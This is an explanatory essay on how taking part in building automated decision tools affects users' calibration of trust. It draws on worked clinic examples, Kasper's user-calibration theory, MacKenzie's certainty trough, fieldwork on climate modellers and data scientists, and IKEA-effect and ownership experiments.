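# How involvement in developing automated decision tools affects users' calibration of trust in them

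## What calibrated trust means and what counts as involvement

An automated decision tool is a computer program that gives a person a prediction, score or recommendation to use in a decision, such as whether to grant a loan, how many spare parts to order, or which patients to telephone before an appointment. Its users sometimes help to make it, for example by telling the designers what it should predict, labelling the examples it learns from, or trying out an early version. Organisations involve users partly because they hope people will more readily accept a tool they helped to make.

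Users' acceptance of a tool is only valuable if the tool performs well, so researchers who study how people work with machines speak of calibrated trust, which is trust that matches the tool's performance. It is hard to predict how involvement affects calibration. Someone who helped build a tool may know where it fails, but may also want it to succeed because they put work into it.

People can trust automation too much or too little. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that researchers still use as a starting point, gives examples of both. Pilots who trusted an autopilot did not take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320. After a navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In paper mills, by contrast, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential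 benefit.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a tool, given what they expect it to do. Reliance is the observable act of following the tool's output. Lee and See separated the two using a scheme from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Other writers in their review defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable, which is a step closer to behaviour. Under either definition, reliance also depends on factors other than trust, such as workload and the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting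 it up takes more effort than it saves.

Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust in automation and what the automation can do. They call it overtrust when trust exceeds capability and distrust when it falls short. The simplest measure of this is the calibration gap, the accuracy a person attributes to a tool minus its measured accuracy. A receptionist who thinks a tool is right 90% of the time, when it is right 80% of the time, has a gap of +10 percentage points.

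A person's trust can match a tool's average capability and still be wrong about the details. Lee and See therefore added resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity, which is how closely trust attaches to a particular function of the tool or a particular moment. If a tool predicts well for regular patients and poorly for new ones, a receptionist whose trust is highly specific would trust its predictions about regular patients and doubt those about new ones.

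Two error rates measure how people use a tool's output from case to case. Over-reliance is following the output when it is wrong, and its rate is the probability that a person follows a wrong output, P(follow | tool wrong). Under-reliance is rejecting the output when it is right, and its rate is P(reject | tool right).

### One hundred cases

Suppose a clinic has a tool that predicts, yes or no, whether a patient will miss an appointment, and it is right in 80 of 100 cases. Three staff members see the same 100 predictions. For each one, they either follow it or decide the opposite, so rejecting a wrong prediction always gives a correct decision.

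| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs followed (of 80) | 78 | 60 | 76 |
| Wrong outputs followed (of 20) | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| All outputs followed (of 100) | 94 | 66 | 82 |
| Over-reliance rate | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| Under-reliance rate | 2.5% | 25% | 5% |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 74 | 90 |

User A's 82 correct decisions are the 78 right outputs A followed plus the 4 wrong ones A rejected, and the other two totals are calculated the same way. A relies on the tool most and does slightly better than the tool alone. B is far more sceptical and does worse than the tool alone, with 74 correct decisions against 80, because B rejects 20 right outputs as well as 14 wrong ones.

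B is much better than A at telling good outputs from bad, but makes fewer correct decisions because B follows the tool too little overall. One way to measure this ability is to subtract the rate at which someone follows wrong outputs from the rate at which they follow right ones. The difference is 17.5 points for A (97.5 minus 80), 45 for B and 65 for C. C catches the same number of the tool's mistakes as B but rejects only 4 good predictions.

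The amount of reliance alone is even less informative. C follows 82 outputs. A fourth person who also followed 82, chosen at random, would follow about 66 of the right ones and 16 of the wrong ones, and would make about 69 correct decisions, 21 fewer than C. That person might still know that the tool is right 80% of the time, in which case their calibration gap would be zero.

Someone with A's record could also have an accurate opinion of the tool. A user who knows that the tool is right in 80 cases out of 100, but who cannot spot its errors and would do worse without it, does best to follow it every time. Their over-reliance rate would then be 100% because they don't know where the tool fails, not because they overestimate it.

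The ranking also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which a count of correct decisions ignores. If following a wrong output does more than 1.8 times the harm of rejecting a right one, B's mistakes (6 wrong outputs followed and 20 right ones rejected) do less harm in total than A's (16 and 2). A clinic that loses an hour of a doctor's time to each missed appointment but only a phone call to each false alarm would need to know which predictions were wrong, and in which direction, before preferring A or B.

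### Kasper's theory of user calibration

The idea that designers should aim for accurate confidence rather than maximum confidence predates current AI. Kasper (1996) proposed in *A Theory of Decision Support System Design for User Calibration* that a decision support system (then the usual name for software that helps managers make decisions) should bring the user's confidence in a decision into line with the quality of that decision. Perfect calibration in this sense means the two are equal.

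Kasper's target concerns the decision that person and tool reach together, whereas the calibration gap concerns the tool alone. User C makes 90 correct decisions in 100, so C would be well calibrated in Kasper's sense if C's average confidence were 90%. C would be well calibrated about the tool if C estimated its accuracy at 80%. A user can get one of these right and the other wrong.

The theory prescribes three properties for the system: expressiveness, visibility and inquirability. Mathiyalakan (2008), in *An Examination of Decision Confidence and Illusion of Control*, describes expressiveness as the tone in which the system presents the symbols of its dialogue with the user, and visibility as the user's ability to see the system and the specific problem at hand. The paper describes inquirability as the extent to which the system's design serves user calibration. This definition is nearly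 circular, but the word suggests that the user can put questions to the system.

The tests have been few, and their results depend on the conditions. Ashford and Kasper (2003), in *A Test of the Theory of DSS Design for User Calibration*, presented problems as either text or diagrams. Diagrams improved calibration when the problems were new, but the difference disappeared as the problems became familiar. The experiment addressed expressiveness and visibility but not inquirability. Tang, Hess and colleagues (2011), in *The Effects of Visualization and Interactivity on Calibration in Financial Decision-Making*, found that visualisation and interactivity each raised confidence among 157 participants. Accuracy rose only when the interface offered both, so either feature alone could make people more confident without making them more accurate.

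Earlier experiments on what-if analysis, the spreadsheet function that lets a user change a number and see the consequences, produced similar results. As Mathiyalakan recounts, Davis and Kottemann gave people a production planning task and found that those with the what-if function thought it superior to unaided planning, although it brought them no advantage. Kottemann, Davis and Remus later found that users of the function were highly confident but performed significantly worse than people without it. Marsden and Mathiyalakan got a different result with a lending task. They paid participants by performance and charged them for using the system, and those participants judged correctly that the function was not helping. So the illusion is not inevitable, and it may weaken when people have money at stake. Together, the experiments show that users can be highly confident without making better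 decisions, but the systems were simple by present standards, and none of the experiments shows how large the effect would be with a current AI system.

### Why the measures disagree

To find out whether people's trust in a tool is calibrated, researchers can ask them how much they trust it, watch how often they follow it, or ask how accurate they think it is. These methods often give conflicting results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on people deciding with AI advice, most of them from 2023 to 2025, and its account of the measures explains much of the conflict.

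Trust questionnaires record users' impressions. People can rate a system highly because it tends to agree with them, whether or not it is right. They can also give a low rating to a system they keep using because they have to. Raees and Papangelis conclude that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on a system appropriately. Measures of liking have the same weakness. The Rotterdam School of Management (RSM, 2014) described two experiments with decision support systems, one on producing ideas for a business problem and the other on designing a marketing campaign. Users' evaluations of the systems showed no significant positive correlation with actual performance in either experiment.

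Usage measures have a different defect, which is that they ignore whether the AI's advice was correct. The agreement fraction, reported in 8 of the 22 studies, is the share of decisions that match the AI's advice. The switch fraction, also reported in 8 studies, is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. In the clinic, A's agreement fraction is 94% and C's is 82%, but those figures don't show that C makes better decisions. Final accuracy, reported in 16 studies, shows that C does better but not why.

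People often agree with a tool because they had already reached the same answer. Suppose User A, working alone, would have been correct in 70 of the 80 cases where the tool is right and in 10 of the 20 where it is wrong. With the tool, A follows 78 of the right outputs, which corrects 8 of the 10 mistakes A would have made in those cases. A also follows 16 of the 20 wrong outputs, an over-reliance rate of 80%, but A would have been wrong anyway in 10 of those cases and gave up a correct answer in only 6. To separate influence from coincidence, 20 of the 22 studies had participants decide at least once before they saw the advice. Schemmer and colleagues introduced two measures for such designs in 2023. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person who starts out wrong switches to correct advice, here 8 out of 10. Relative self-reliance is the share in which a person who starts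 out right keeps that answer despite wrong advice, here 4 out of 10.

A user's estimate of a tool's accuracy comes closest to measuring calibration directly, and the calibration gap depends on it. But the estimate is one number for the whole tool, so it doesn't show whether the user knows which outputs to doubt. It also reflects whichever cases the user happened to see.

The error rates are limited because they grade each decision by its outcome. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, defines under-reliance more strictly as rejecting useful AI despite credible evidence that it performs well, and over-reliance as following AI despite evidence that it is unreliable. By this standard, a new user who ignores a good tool with no known record has not necessarily made an error of judgement. Irlenbusch adds that some people refuse a system on principle, for reasons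 of agency or dignity, and that calibration cannot be inferred from use or acceptance alone. People who took part in a tool's development usually have more evidence about it than others, so assessing their calibration requires examining how they use that evidence.

### Kinds of involvement

Involvement means taking part in designing, training, configuring or testing a tool, before or during its use. People learn quite different things from these tasks. Lee and See divide the information on which trust can rest into performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers made it), which is a useful way to sort what people learn.

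People who help set a tool's goals learn its purpose. A receptionist who helps decide that the clinic's tool should predict missed appointments and ignore late arrivals, or that a false alarm matters less than a miss, understands what the tool is for. She doesn't learn from this how often it is right, but knowing its purpose may still raise her trust. In an experiment by Muir and Moray that Lee and See discuss, operators began with a high level of trust in the automation because they had read a description of its purpose.

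People who label data mark the correct answer on each past case, and the tool learns from these labels. Labelers see the range of cases and find out which ones are hard even for a person. They do not see the tool's predictions unless someone shows them, and careful labels do not guarantee an accurate tool.

Choosing the inputs or the training algorithm is process control, meaning a say in how the model is made. It can help people make good guesses about where the model is weak. For example, a nurse who knows that the tool has no information on bus routes might expect it to do badly with patients from outlying villages. Lee and See note that people estimate performance from their understanding of the process. Such an estimate can be sound, but it remains an inference until somebody checks it.

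Users can correct a tool's outputs in two ways. They can override or adjust the result in a particular case without changing the model. This is outcome control, a say in how the model's outputs are used, and it is prominent in experiments on algorithm aversion, people's reluctance to use an algorithm that performs better than they do. Users can also make corrections that go back into the model as training data. Either way, they see real errors, though perhaps an unrepresentative sample. For example, staff who review only the patients the tool flagged will learn about its false alarms but little about the patients it failed to flag.

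Testing is the task that bears most directly on performance, and how much users learn from it depends on the test. A held-out test uses cases that played no part in building or refining the tool. Testers who reuse the training cases will usually get a score that overstates the tool's accuracy. Small tests can also be misleading. If a tool is right 80% of the time, a person who tries it on 20 new cases has about a one-in-five chance of seeing it get at least 18 right, and may conclude that it is right 90% of the time.

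Real projects combine these tasks. Someone who attends one meeting about goals and someone who spends six months correcting outputs may both count as "involved", but a finding about how one task affects trust is weak evidence about how another does.

### When the tool changes along with the judgement

Any comparison of involved and uninvolved users is confounded because involvement can change the tool as well as the users' judgement of it. Suppose staff at a clinic believe their tool is right in 90% of cases when it is right in 80%. They spend a month with the designers and suggest two new inputs, which raise its accuracy to 90%. Their calibration gap closes even though their estimate has not changed. Staff at a second clinic spend the month checking the same original tool against its record and lower their estimate from 90% to 80%, which also closes the gap. The change in the gap is the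 change in the estimate minus the change in accuracy, so an evaluator who reports only that the gap shrank by 10 points has not shown that users' judgement of the tool improved.

Rising trust is just as ambiguous. Users may trust a tool more because it has improved or because they are attached to something they helped build.

Experiments on decision support systems have found both effects. In *The Effect of User-Developed DDS Applications of Forecasting Decision-Making Performance* (Kasper, 1985), participants in a business game who developed their own models made significantly better forecasts of their firm's results, so higher confidence in that group could have been justified. *Active Involvement, Familiarity, Framing, and the Illusion of Control* (Kahai, Solieri and Felo, 1998) found that taking an active part in building a model and entering its data inflated people's expectations of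 success, with no corresponding difference in how well they decided.

The many newer studies of AI advice help less with this question than their number might suggest. Raees and Papangelis observe that the field has not sufficiently studied users' ability to contest or change the AI's assistance. Of the 22 studies they cover, 20 used lay participants, mostly crowd workers hired online, who had no part in making the system.

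To separate the two effects, researchers need to compare how involved users and newcomers judge the same tool. They can keep the original version and the version that the users helped to change, measure both on a held-out test, and ask both groups to judge each one. If the involved users rate a version higher than newcomers do, the difference lies in the people, and the held-out test shows which group's judgment is more accurate. If newcomers make better decisions with the changed version than with the original, the tool has improved. Even in this comparison, people who volunteered may have thought well of the tool from the start, so researchers should assign involvement at random where they can. Weeks of labelling or correcting cases may also make people better at the task itself, which would raise their scores with either version or with no tool.

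## What historical and ethnographic studies found about people who build models

The people most involved in a model are those who build it for a living. Sociologists and anthropologists have interviewed such people, and sometimes worked beside them, to find out who doubts a technology and who does not. The best-known of these studies are about missile guidance and climate models rather than tools that advise a clinic or a bank. But like the designers of any prediction tool, the builders had to judge how well their technology would perform in cases they had not yet seen.

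### The certainty trough

In *Inventing Accuracy*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1990) examined how engineers made long-range nuclear missiles accurate. He drew on 140 interviews with guidance and navigation technologists, air force and navy officers, and defence officials, including the former US defence secretaries Robert McNamara and James Schlesinger. Nobody could observe a missile's accuracy under wartime conditions. The United States tested its land-based missiles by firing them from California towards the Marshall Islands, but in a war they would have flown over the Arctic to the Soviet Union. Estimates of wartime accuracy therefore depended on assumptions about how far the test results applied to the Arctic route.

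MacKenzie found that people's uncertainty about a technology varied with their distance from those who produce knowledge about it, and summed up the pattern in a curve called the certainty trough. Uncertainty is high among the engineers and analysts who produce the knowledge. It is lowest among people who are committed to the technology but only use what the producers tell them, such as officials who run a missile programme. It rises again among outsiders who are alienated from the technology and the organisations behind it.

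Builders have more reason for doubt than others because they remember the tests that failed and the choices that could have gone the other way. The reports that reach committed users leave out most of this detail. The sociologist Harry Collins, whose work on televised science MacKenzie cites, had argued that findings look more certain from a distance for much the same reason. Alienated outsiders don't see the detail either, but they distrust the people who vouch for the result. An engineer and an opponent may therefore be equally doubtful, though only the engineer can name the component most likely to fail. In Lee and See's terms, the engineer's doubt has more specificity.

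*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) presented the curve as a correction to the common expectation that people who know a technology best trust it most, while the ignorant fear it. Several studies pointed to the more complicated pattern, but the curve is schematic and its axes have no units. The missile interviews could not show whose level of doubt was right, because nobody has fired these missiles in a nuclear war.

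If the pattern holds for decision tools, the effect of involvement should depend on where a person starts. The clinic's appointment tool, for example, is right 80% of the time, but the manager who bought it thinks it is right 95% of the time, and a receptionist who resents it thinks 60%. If the manager spends several months with the designers, she will see mislabelled records and abandoned versions, so her doubts should grow and her calibration gap of +15 points should shrink. The receptionist starts on the far side of the trough. A few meetings may turn her into a committed user who overtrusts the tool, with an estimate that rises past 80% towards the manager's original view. Only longer and closer work would bring her doubts back and make her estimate accurate.

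This prediction goes further than MacKenzie's evidence, since the curve compares people in different positions and doesn't track anyone moving between them. It also assumes that builders doubt the tool about as much as they should. If a tool is right 80% of the time, a designer who thinks it is right 65% of the time is as badly calibrated as a manager who thinks it is right 95% of the time.

### Climate modellers who missed their models' faults

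In *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen reported that climate modellers were sometimes less able than some users to identify the shortcomings of their own models. Her finding challenges the assumption that builders are the best judges of what they build. Lahsen interviewed modellers and the atmospheric scientists who dealt with them, and observed them at work. The paper concerns general circulation models, the computer models that scientists use to project how greenhouse gas emissions will change the climate.

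*Truth Machines* (2006), a post on Climate Audit, a blog critical of mainstream climate science, quotes Lahsen's account of meteorologists at the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado. The meteorologists, most of them trained to analyse weather from observations, wanted a chance to check the models and complained that the modellers had a "fortress mentality". One said the developers had built a shell around themselves that outside ideas could not enter. Lahsen inferred that users further from the development work sometimes knew of limitations that the modellers were "unwilling, and perhaps unable," to accept.

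Whether modellers were unwilling to discuss a fault or unable to see it matters a great deal for calibration. A modeller who knows about a fault but won't discuss it with critics may still judge the model accurately, while one who cannot see the fault overtrusts the model, at least in that respect. Interviews and observation can suggest which is happening, but an outsider who gets no answer will find it hard to tell.

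Lahsen gives several causes. The modellers had cut themselves off from people with knowledge they lacked, such as how real storms develop. They had also invested years of work and much of their professional standing in the models, which made faults harder to admit and perhaps harder to notice (psychologists study related effects as "ownership"). Finally, no modeller was close to every part of a model, because people at several sites had built it.

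The computer scientist Steve Easterbrook, who visited NCAR in 2010, describes an extensive division of labour in the centre's Community Earth System Model. The model has seven components, including the atmosphere, the oceans, rivers and sea ice. Each has its own community of expert developers and its own users, who often run it without the others. An oceanographer who helped write the ocean component and runs it with the atmosphere component is a producer of the first and a user of the second. This person would be at two points on MacKenzie's curve, doubtful about the ocean component but too confident about the atmosphere component. Lahsen called for an account of uncertainty that includes more dimensions than distance and allows for people's positions to change.

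The complaints from NCAR are not neutral evidence, because the meteorologists wanted access that the modellers were not giving them. Some of the other evidence is ambiguous, such as Lahsen's account, also quoted on Climate Audit, of modellers who joked about a "dream button" that would blow up a satellite when its data contradicted their model. Lahsen thought such jokes might show that the modellers recognised their tendency to favour the model. A reader of the blog replied that people who joke about destroying the evidence are acknowledging uncertainty rather than denying it.

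Isaac Held, a climate modeller, joined the same discussion to object to the stereotype. Held wrote that some modellers oversell their work and others are too critical of it, but that most spend the bulk of their time comparing models with observations. They ask, for example, why their simulated El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, recurs too quickly, or why summer rain in the American Midwest peaks in mid-afternoon in the model but at night in reality. Held also defended scientists who suspected an error in temperature measurements that disagreed with the models. He argued that models, observations and simple theory all agree that the upper air in the tropics warms more than the surface during an El Niño. The scientists therefore had evidence beyond the models for questioning long-term measurements that showed otherwise, though trusting a model over a measurement can also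 be a mistake.

*A Journey into Model Land*, an anthropologist's essay from the Society for Cultural Anthropology, likewise reports that even people who work closely with climate models recognise that the models are likely to be wrong. This is compatible with Lahsen's finding, since a person can admit that a model has faults and still miss a particular one.

A tight-knit group may find its own errors harder to see. Duede and Evans (2024), in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, argue that when scientists share problems, data, methods and collaborators, they understand and trust one another's work more, but they also become more dependent on one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence. As scientists grow closer, they argue, findings seem more valid to them while genuine replication becomes less likely. Duede and Evans write about science in general, but their argument would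 also apply to a user who joins a design team. Working on the tool gives her reasons to doubt it, but it also brings her closer to its makers, who share and may reinforce any belief she has in it.

### Testing a model against other models

Builders can also check their work diligently but against the wrong thing. In *Escape from model-land*, Thompson and Smith (2019) use "model-land" for an imaginary world in which simulations are perfect. Both work on modelling, and they argue from experience in fields including weather forecasting, energy demand and lifeboat operations. They did not measure how many modellers make the mistakes they describe.

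Working in model-land is comfortable because everything in it is well defined and the statistical methods are all valid. It can also be good for a career, since there is always more to explore. Modellers often use the same words for a simulated quantity and the real one, such as "global average surface temperature", which makes it easier for readers to confuse the two. A team that evaluates its work inside model-land, for instance by comparing one model with another, will nearly always find some improvement, but this doesn't show that the model is good enough for the decision somebody wants to base on it.

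The improvement may not be real, because adding realistic detail can make a model less accurate. In the butterfly effect, a tiny error in the starting conditions of a chaotic system leads to a very different outcome. Forecasters deal with this by running a model many times from slightly different starting points. Thompson and Smith describe a further problem, the hawkmoth effect, in which a tiny error in the model's equations has a similar effect even if the starting conditions are perfect. Running several different models doesn't solve this, because there are infinitely many possible sets of equations and no reason to think that the few available ones represent them fairly.

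Agreement between models readily inspires confidence, but Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton (2010) argue in *What does it mean when climate models agree?* that researchers should assess how independent the models are before treating their agreement as support. Suppose two tools each answer yes or no and are each right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so when they agree they are right in 64 cases out of 68, or about 94%. But if both learned from the same flawed records and make exactly the same mistakes, they always agree and are still right only 80% of the time. A designer who assumed independence would then overestimate the accuracy of the agreed answers by 14 percentage points.

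Thompson and Smith see two ways out of model-land. The more effective is to test the model repeatedly on outcomes that were not used to build it. This is possible in what they call weather-like tasks, where the outcome is soon known. Forecasting missed appointments is weather-like, since the clinic knows within days whether each prediction was right, so the designers have little excuse for judging a new version only by comparing it with the old one. Failing a test on past cases that the modellers have already used is good evidence that a model is inadequate, but passing such a test is only weak evidence that it is adequate.

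In climate-like tasks the outcome arrives too late to help, so modellers have to use expert judgement about how the model relates to reality, informed by how well it reproduces the past. In Thompson and Smith's example, climate models produced a range for global temperature in 2100 that was supposed to contain the true value with 90% probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) judged the probability to be only about two-thirds.

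The researchers who made this correction had worked on the underlying models and simulations, so Lahsen's finding is not a general rule about builders. These builders openly doubted their models and quantified that doubt when their task was to predict what would happen in the world. Nobody will know until 2100 whether their doubt was the right size.

### People who build machine-learning systems

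No published study appears to have tested whether the certainty trough applies to machine learning by asking the builders, users and opponents of one system how accurate they think it is. But researchers have watched and interviewed people who build machine learning systems.

The closest parallel to Lahsen's fieldwork is Passi and Jackson's *Trust in Data Science* (2018). Passi worked as a data scientist from June to November 2017 on a team of eight to eleven people at a large American e-commerce and media company. The paper follows two projects, one to predict which customers would leave and one on special financing. It describes four recurring sources of doubt: numbers open to more than one interpretation, results that did or did not fit intuition, data of uncertain credibility, and models that were hard to inspect. The people they studied readily acknowledged that their data, models and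 numbers were partial and messy, which fits the high-doubt end of MacKenzie's curve.

The company's staff dealt with these doubts in two ways. Data scientists reproduced one another's models and results, a practice Passi and Jackson call algorithmic witnessing. People with different expertise also assessed the systems together and negotiated over which performance measures mattered, a practice the researchers call deliberative accountability. This second practice included people who knew things the modellers didn't, but its purpose was to give everyone enough trust to act. Passi and Jackson did not test whether that trust matched the models' accuracy, and people who negotiate can still agree on a wrong figure.

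*Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (2021), an interview study of practitioners at smaller companies, found that builders differ in how much they doubt "black box" models, whose workings people cannot readily inspect. Eight interviewees were ambivalent about automated explanations for such models, and some regarded the models as a normal part of the job. Four others were deeply worried about black-box models. Their companies would use one to support human work, especially on repetitive tasks, but not to replace human intuition. Three interviewees wanted explanations for non-technical users in cases where overconfidence was a concern. These builders evidently thought that users might trust the models too much, which is consistent with the certainty trough, but this is their opinion and not a measurement of users' trust.

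In later fieldwork for *Pixels and Weights*, a doctoral thesis in sociology from Lund University, Engdahl followed people who develop computer-vision models. The thesis emphasises the collective work of adapting a model to a new setting. Users could learn about a tool's faults during that work, since a model that performs well where its designers built it can perform badly elsewhere.

Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, came closer to comparing people in different positions. They interviewed seven AI practitioners, each from a different company, and seven decision subjects, or people affected by an AI-assisted decision. Five of the subjects had applied for jobs, one for a loan, and one for access to a service. The interviews lasted about 50 minutes on average.

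Practitioners said that users' trust depends heavily on their relationship with the team behind the system. One, a research manager at a large company, said that this trust forms before the system exists and is "very strong in the co-design phase". If that is right, co-design may not calibrate trust, because users cannot yet judge the tool's performance. They may instead rely on the team's past work, which is reasonable evidence, or on how much they like the designers, which is not. Unless they revise their opinion when test results arrive, they will trust the tool equally whether it works well or badly.

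The practitioners also had fairly weak ways of finding out whether users' trust was justified. One suggested that trust is intact as long as users keep using the system and don't complain much. Another pointed out that people may follow a system's recommendations because they have no alternative. Three practitioners thought it important to be open about how they worked, for example how they had prepared the data. The research manager said that trust was no longer a problem once clients had heard how a system worked. But an explanation that removes a client's doubts improves calibration only if those doubts were unfounded.

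Decision subjects had different concerns, and none of them mentioned the development team's working process as a reason for trust. They wanted to be able to influence or contest a decision, and some felt that the system had filtered them out. Practitioners who discussed interactive features saw them mainly as a way for users to explore a system and request explanations. People who accept an invitation to take part may therefore expect a chance to change the outcome when the people inviting them mean to offer a chance to learn about the tool.

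These interviews do not test the trough. Vereschak and colleagues did not interview the users who make decisions with the systems, who would occupy the middle of the curve. The decision subjects were not judging systems that the practitioners had built, and much of what the practitioners said was about winning other people's trust rather than how far they trusted their own work. The participants were a small convenience sample, recruited partly through colleagues and friends. People at a distance are also not always doubtful. Vereschak and colleagues cite research by Ramesh and others in which people subject to AI-assisted financial decisions overtrusted the AI because they regarded it as a higher authority. These people were distant but not alienated, whereas the doubters at the far end of MacKenzie's scheme are both.

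It has also become harder to say who counts as a builder. Vereschak and colleagues note that several independent companies now often share the work of producing an AI system, each with limited control over what the others do. A hospital team that configures another company's language model to summarise patient records has built only the final part of the system. The team may be properly sceptical of its own instructions to the model but still trust the model's general abilities without checking them, like an oceanographer who uses an atmospheric model built by someone else.

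### Whether building a model causes doubt

Fieldwork is good for showing how doubt is distributed and uncovering reasons that no questionnaire would have covered, such as the meteorologists' exclusion at NCAR. It provides much weaker evidence that involvement changed anyone's mind, because people don't end up in their positions at random. Engineers may doubt missiles because they build them, or cautious people may be drawn to engineering. An official may be put in charge of a programme because he already believes in it.

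A team's average confidence in its tool can also rise because doubters leave. Suppose six of ten designers think their tool is right 90% of the time and four think 70%, for an average of 82%. If the four doubters resign in frustration, the average rises to 90%, although nobody has changed their opinion. A researcher who interviewed the team only at the start and the end might conclude that building the tool had made the designers more confident. The same thing can happen in a participatory project if sceptical users stop coming to meetings.

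An ethnographer who stays for months can watch a particular engineer find a fault and become more doubtful. This is good evidence of how the change happened in one person, but it doesn't show whether the engineer would have become just as doubtful by using the finished tool for the same length of time. An engineer may also admit more to a colleague than to a sponsor. For these reasons, measuring calibration requires private numerical estimates from each person, recorded before the test results come in.

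## Psychological reasons why involvement could sharpen or distort trust

Fieldwork suggests that builders sometimes doubt a technology more than its users do and sometimes miss faults the users can see. Psychologists have proposed mechanisms that would explain either result. Involved people may learn about the tool, come to feel it is theirs, feel in control of it, appreciate having had a say, or dwell on the errors they saw. Much of the evidence comes from experiments with storage boxes, management teams and pieces of writing, so applying it to decision tools is partly conjecture.

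### Learning where the tool fails

Someone who corrects a tool's outputs or tries out an early version sees which cases the tool gets wrong and may notice what those cases have in common. From this she forms a mental model of how the tool behaves and uses it to predict errors in new cases. If learning is the only effect of her involvement, her calibration gap should shrink towards zero whether the tool is good or bad. She should also follow more of its right outputs and fewer of its wrong ones.

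*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) describes a good mental model of an AI as one that includes its "error boundaries", meaning an understanding of when the AI is likely to err. The researchers found that showing people the AI's confidence in each case improved their trust calibration. However, they did not measure anyone's mental model, and a person can read a confidence score without having a good mental model.

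*Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a later experiment, came closer. Novices practised diagnosing cancer with or without an AI's help and then made further diagnoses. Those who had practised with the AI were better at telling its correct recommendations from its incorrect ones. Their confidence in their own diagnoses also matched their accuracy more closely, even when they no longer had the AI. On a scale where zero is perfect calibration, novices who never had the AI's help scored −0.136, those who had it only in practice scored −0.102, and those who had it only for the later diagnoses scored −0.076. Practising with the AI therefore improved calibration less than having its help during the later diagnoses.

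These novices used the AI but had no part in making it. They may also have learned more about cancer than about the AI, since a person who gets better at diagnosis can spot a wrong recommendation without having a mental model of how the tool behaves.

Researchers do not yet know whether people learn more from building a model than from using one. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) sets out a teaching framework that gives students more influence over an algorithm at each step, and predicts that they will calibrate their reliance better with each one. It calls this a hypothesis that still needs testing, because the research behind it studied people who rely on finished algorithms, not students who build their own.

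### Ownership and the IKEA effect

Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is "mine", whoever legally owns it. According to *Vibe Interventions* (2026), it can develop through perceived control, intimate knowledge and self-investment. A receptionist who spends months learning where the tool fails gains intimate knowledge of it, so she may also become attached to it.

Ownership could distort trust. People like to think their effort was worthwhile, so they value what it produced. Finishing something also makes them feel competent. Most people think well of themselves and may extend that opinion to things they made. These effects don't depend on how well the tool works, so ownership should raise the calibration gap for both good and bad tools.

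The best-known evidence is the IKEA effect, named after the retailer whose customers assemble their own furniture. In *The IKEA Effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) randomly assigned 52 participants either to assemble a plain storage box or to inspect an identical one already assembled. They then bid real money for the box, under rules that gave them no reason to bid more or less than it was worth to them. Builders bid $0.78 on average, and those who inspected it bid $0.48. Builders also liked the box more, rating it 3.81 on a seven-point scale against 2.50.

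In another experiment, people folded origami frogs and cranes and bid an average of $0.23 for their own work. Other people bid $0.05 for the same pieces, and $0.27 for pieces folded by experts. To check whether the builders were just sentimental, Norton and colleagues asked 14 more students to fold a crane, bid for it, and guess what the average student would bid. They bid $0.19 and guessed $0.21. Although the sample was very small, the students apparently held a mistaken belief that others would value the crane as much as they did, and were not just fond of it.

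The effect depended on finishing the job. People who built a small Lego set bid $0.84 for it and $0.42 for the set their partner had built. Those who built a set and then took it apart bid $0.43 for their own and $0.29 for their partner's, a difference that was not statistically significant. This second group had handled the pieces for longer, so contact alone cannot explain the effect. In the last experiment, which had 39 participants, people who finished a storage box bid $1.46 for it, while those who had to stop two steps before the end bid $0.59.

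If decision tools work the same way, users should feel more ownership of a tool that is put into use than of one whose pilot is cancelled. Norton and colleagues also suspect that joint projects weaken the effect by spreading ownership across many contributors. A receptionist who was one of thirty people consulted may feel very little ownership of the tool.

*When labor leads to persuasion* (Pelled, 2023) pooled 45 studies of how effort affects valuation and found an average effect of 0.57 standard deviations. Studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature, and correcting for this reduced the estimate to 0.38. If valuations follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would mean that the average builder values the product more than about 65% of non-builders do. The effect was larger in studies where effort produced more psychological ownership.

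People may not need to work on a tool to value it more. Białek, Gao and colleagues pooled 26 samples in *Owning leads to valuing* and found that owning something raises its value to the owner by about 0.57 standard deviations. An employer who keeps telling staff that a tool is theirs might therefore get some of this effect without involving them in its development.

### A portfolio that people liked but did not overrate

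A person can overpay for a box and still judge correctly how much it holds. Testing whether ownership distorts judgement of performance therefore requires a product that can perform well or badly, such as an investment. *MyPortfolio* (Brunner, Gamm and Mill, 2022) reports a preregistered online experiment of this kind with 496 people in the United States.

Each participant built one of two portfolios by adjusting the weights of its assets until it matched a given risk and return. Only one set of weights worked, so nobody could tailor the portfolio to their own taste. Participants then valued and traded both portfolios, with the same information about each. Because everyone had built a portfolio, any difference in how they treated the two would come from which one they had built.

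Participants felt more attached to the portfolio they had built, with the median participant "moderately attached" to it and "slightly attached" to the other. But the lowest price at which they would sell was practically the same, at 124.13 units of the experiment's currency for their own portfolio and 124.30 for the other. The difference was 0.14%, and the confidence interval ruled out anything much over half a percent in either direction. Participants also expected the same payoff and range of outcomes from both. When they learned that a portfolio had gained or lost value, they chose to sell their own 36% of the time and the other 38% of the time, which was not a significant difference.

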